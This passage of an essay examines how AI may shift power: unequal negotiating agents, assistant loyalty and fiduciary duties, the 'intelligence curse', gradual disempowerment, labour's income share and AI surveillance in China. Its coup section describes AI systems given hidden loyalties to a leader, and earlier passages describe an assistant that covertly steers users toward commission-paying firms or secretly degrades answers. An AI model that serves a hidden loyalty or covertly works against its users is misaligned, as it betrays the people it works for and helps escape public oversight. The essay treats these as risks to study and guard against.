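The gap between strong and weak agents may persist. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker opponents. Letting a model think for longer didn't reliably improve its bargaining, so a rich user may not be able to win just by spending more on each negotiation. Unequal results that come from unequal agents are called agentic inequality, and the prices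 of the strongest models and the restrictions on them make it more likely.

### Whether AI narrows gaps in skill

Early experiments pointed towards more equality. Shah and Levy list studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI made people more productive at writing, customer service, consulting and job hunting, and the less skilled often gained most. That makes sense, because a good draft helps a weak writer more than a strong one. There were already exceptions in software development and entrepreneurship.

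In most of that work, a person used AI to do a task better. In newer experiments the AI does the task itself, and their results are less encouraging. Liang and Xu describe a 2025 experiment in which Imas and colleagues had people write instructions for the same model. The differences between people carried over into the results and grew. Vaccaro and colleagues organised a 2026 competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that conducted 182,812 negotiations. The strategy in those instructions was a central reason some agents did better than others.

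In Project Deal, employees who told Claude to bargain hard got no significant benefit, which seems to contradict this. But "lowball at first" is closer to a tone than a strategy, and the interviews took less than ten minutes. Skill may matter more when people have time to work on their instructions.

AI therefore seems to narrow gaps when people have to meet a fixed standard, but may preserve or widen them when people compete. A lawsuit involves both. Almost anyone can now write a complaint that a court will accept for filing, and in Cohen-Sasson's data apparent first-time filers submitted 79% of the AI-flagged complaints and 70% of the rest. But once an opponent challenges the complaint, first-time filers do no better than before.

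### Whom the assistant serves

All of this assumes that the agent works for its user. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, hope that loyal agents will challenge unfair charges, compare contracts and find other people with the same complaint. Finding other tenants with the same complaint could help even in the rent dispute, because a landlord who can easily replace one tenant would struggle to replace everyone in the building.

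Online platforms can block AI agents and so prevent much of what they could do for their users. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, the court issued a preliminary injunction that points towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's. Pattison and colleagues, one of whom works for an AI company, instead want people to be normally allowed to send an agent to any platform they may use themselves. A platform could restrict the agent only to prevent a concrete harm.

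The agent's developer may also have interests that differ from the user's. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to find a removal firm, and it finds two that are equally good. One charges $900, and the other charges $1,000 but pays the developer a $50 commission. The developer earns more if the assistant picks the second firm, and Project Deal suggests that the tenant won't notice the overpayment.

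The law already deals with this problem for lawyers and trustees through fiduciary duties, which require them to put the client's interests before their own. If the same duty applied to an AI assistant, the developer would have to refuse the commission, or at least disclose it and get the tenant's consent. The developer would also have to keep the tenant's information confidential and say when it was substituting a weaker model. Anthropic's abandoned policy of secretly giving worse answers to suspected competitors would have been a plain breach. The assistant would have to give unwelcome advice, as Dela Torre's lawyer did, even if users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

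Developers currently promise much less. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* notes that in October 2025 OpenAI changed its terms to forbid using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice without a licensed professional. If developers had to pay for every mistake, they might enforce such terms and refuse all legal questions, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. A duty of loyalty alone would be easier for developers to accept, because they would be penalized for taking a commission but not for an honest error about a notice period.

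Conflicts between users are harder to handle. A law firm normally can't represent both the landlord and the tenant in a dispute, but one AI company may well serve both. Forbidding this would leave people with fewer good models to choose from. A more practical rule would bar the developer from passing information between the two users or making the model favor whichever one pays more.

Regulators would also have to test for loyalty, because an agent can fail its user without anyone intending it. Liang and Xu couldn't determine why Alibaba's best model concedes so much as a seller, but a person who sold through it would still lose the money.

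## Whether governments and firms still need citizens

A loyal AI agent running on a strong model can argue well for its user, but the user still needs leverage. People could lose much of that leverage if governments and firms rely on AI instead of citizens for work and income.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can remove whoever is in charge, by voting or by revolt. A state funded by its citizens' work therefore gains from good schools and reliable courts. Companies respond to the same incentive. Silicon Valley firms gave programmers stock options and did their laundry because programmers could leave for a competitor.

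If AI does the work more cheaply, companies earn money from their AI systems, and governments tax those companies instead of wages. A government in this position may be richer than before and easily able to pay for schools, but it no longer has a financial reason to. Some people object that parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine reply that somebody still has to fund the school.

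A government's financial incentive to invest in schooling can disappear long before human work becomes worthless, because the government pays the whole bill but collects only part of the gain in taxes. In an invented example, schooling costs the government 1 per pupil and raises the pupil's income by 5, which returns 1.5 at a 30% tax rate. If automation cuts the gain to 2, the pupil keeps 1.4 and the government gets back 0.6. The government then loses 0.4 per pupil, even though the schooling still produces twice what it costs. At this tax rate, the government loses money once the gain falls below about 3.3.

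Votes can restore the incentive to fund schools. If ministers value the support of grateful parents at 0.5, schooling returns 1.1 in total and the schools stay open. In a democracy, then, automation produces the curse only if votes also lose their influence on ministers.

Pensioners do little paid work and can't strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. That is encouraging for people whose work AI might replace, but the workers who pay for pensions have a reason to support them because they expect to retire one day. A population living off a few AI companies would have to tax owners who never expect to need such support.

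### What oil states show

Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a natural resource, usually oil. Such countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that can sell oil depends less on taxing a productive population.

But oil states differ enormously. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushes some autocrats to build welfare states. *Position*,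 a paper on taxing AI (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the figures above.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones. They have more hope for democracies. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

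Norway also complicates the warning sign that Drago and Laine propose. They say the curse will be taking hold when rich countries' budgets, which got an average of 11.5% of their revenue from corporate taxes in 2022, look more like those of resource states. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet almost three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. In these two countries, the source of the money matters less than who could control the government before the money arrived.

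The oil comparison may be too optimistic. Oil states need people to guard the wells and staff the ministries, and they know the oil will run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. AI might replace the guards and officials too, and it will keep improving rather than run out. But oil states sell mostly to foreigners, while AI companies sell to ordinary people and to businesses that depend on ordinary people's spending. AI companies would lose money if they impoverished these customers. Drago and Laine think this protection would be temporary, because companies could increasingly trade with one another. Land and energy would keep their value, so the people who own them would do very well.

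A later essay in *The Intelligence Curse* compares AI with two earlier technologies that changed who held power, bronze and iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and inequality fell. Whether AI resembles bronze or iron depends largely on how much it can do without enormous data centres. Drago and Laine want to make it more like iron by building technologies that keep people economically useful, an approach they take partly from Buterin's d/acc.

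### How one loss leads to another

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds culture to the things that have so far depended on people. Ideas needed human followers to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers.

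They also argue that losses in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse. A company that replaces its workers grows richer. It spends some of the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Those workers then have less income to resist with, as consumers or donors. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Firms adopt AI because their competitors have, and governments adopt it because they fear other governments.

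People might not notice that they are losing relative power, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which now produce more elaborate art and reach a wider audience than ever, but have little influence over the states they live in.

The obvious remedy is to tax AI and share out the proceeds. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models, because income from taxing work could shrink. They use a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of national income:

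(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. With an invented ε of 0.5, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 20% cuts the maximum from about 46% to 18% of national income.

A tax on AI could fill the gap, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would make citizens who used to fund the state depend on it for their income, which would give the state leverage over them. This is a good reason to make such payments hard for a government to withhold, but not to do without them, since people with no wages and no payments would have even less leverage.

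The theory is difficult to test because, in Kulveit and colleagues' model, wages grow at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. Good wages today would therefore not count against it. They suggest tracking other measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The links between economy and state can also work in people's favour. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped swing the US midterm elections in November. Voters could evidently still punish politicians for what the richest companies were doing.

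### A sudden seizure of power

All this would take years, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could help someone seize power much faster. Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and enough refusals can stop them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power, but troops did not storm the Russian parliament as planned, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of AI systems loyal to one leader would remove the risk of refusal.

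The leader might order such systems openly, as head of a government or company. Someone might also build a hidden loyalty into AI that the army later buys. Or a few people might have exclusive access to models far better at planning and hacking than anyone else's. The months when only a laboratory's staff can use a model therefore matter more for this danger than for most others.

A coup of this kind doesn't require mass unemployment, because the plotters would only need to replace the few hundred thousand people who carry weapons and run ministries. Labour could still receive 60% of national income at the time. Measures against the intelligence curse, such as sharing AI profits, would therefore do little to prevent such a coup. Forethought instead recommends building AI that refuses to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and giving access to the strongest systems to several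 institutions that can check one another.

### Whether employers still need workers

AI's ability to do paid work has grown very fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index covers work that a freelancer can do at a computer, so it is weak evidence about nursing or construction, and even office jobs involve more than completing projects.

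The effect on employment is much smaller so far. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers, according to Reuters, though he saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced ones in some sectors. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment among workers in their early twenties had fallen 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. (Irwin and colleagues describe this as a rise in unemployment, which is a different measure.) Employers may be choosing not to hire beginners before they dismiss anyone, in which case the damage would take years to show among experienced staff.

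Labour's share of income looks more alarming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low. On a different measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 when workers received less than half.

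Most of the decline is older than modern AI, however. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows labour's share of non-farm business income falling from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least nine points of the fall had happened by then. AI might explain some of the last few points, but not the earlier decline.

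Economists disagree about what explains the decline in workers' share of economic output. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how business income is recorded. The last would make part of the decline an accounting effect. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the recent gains in productivity also predate AI. If he is right, workers were already losing ground before AI had much effect.

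Barr thinks the outcome depends on competition. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, small businesses could get skills they could never afford before, and the gains would spread. If a handful of companies dominate the market, more income will go to their owners. Even if the gains do spread, it could take a long time. Irwin and colleagues point to Britain from 1790 to 1830, when output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. New jobs eventually appeared, but too late to be much help to a hand-weaver who was 30 in 1790.

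Unions have responded by bargaining over how employers use AI. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, called for more collective bargaining over AI and a say for workers in how companies develop it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so unions are in a stronger position to demand lasting terms now than they will be if AI can do their members' work. The labour share doesn't measure this bargaining power very well, since dockworkers, for example, earn a tiny part of national income but can close a port.

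### Surveillance in China

Governments have also needed people to watch and control other people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants, together about one for every 60 of the country's 16 million people. Page (2026) points out in *AI and democracy* that AI could watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether AI already strengthens an authoritarian government. They matched police purchases of facial-recognition systems with 9,267 reported episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands and threats. A rise of one standard deviation in local unrest led to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in police purchases the next quarter.

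It was harder to find out whether the systems worked. Police buy them where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because some conditions, such as a day without thunderstorms, can make it easier for people to gather when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They used 18 weather variables to predict how much unrest each area should have had, then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

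An additional standard deviation of facial-recognition AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where police had bought cameras as well, the effect fell by at least half, while cameras without AI had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no significant difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments. The main estimate is fairly imprecise, though it holds up when Beraja and colleagues account for local income, population and government revenue.

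Police forces that bought surveillance technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is early, modest evidence that states may come to need fewer people who could refuse an order. The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years, companies that won a contract after unrest had produced about ten more software products, many for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

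Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end in 2020, before modern chatbots, and cover facial recognition, which can identify protesters. AI can now also read millions of private messages for signs of discontent, so the study may understate what a government could do today.

### What AI offers voters

AI can also help citizens watch their governments. In 2016 Brazilian activists built a program called Rosie, which flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them. Page hopes that personal agents will check politicians' statements against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements.

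Page describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people investigated political questions. Those who used AI got better at telling true claims from false ones, by about as much as those who used an ordinary web search. This is reassuring for anyone who feared that chatbots would mislead voters, but it gives little reason to expect a much better informed electorate, since people have had web search for decades. The benefit might be greater for people who would never have searched.

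AI may help more when people have to reach an agreement. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had small groups in Britain give their opinions on divisive questions. A model drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Human mediators are expensive, so even a model that only matched them would allow such discussions to include far more people.

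A government can ignore a statement that everyone in a discussion supports, though it may lose votes if elections are competitive. In an autocracy, a tool that helps people learn how many others share their complaint could be even more powerful, so the government would probably block it or use the discussions to identify the organisers.
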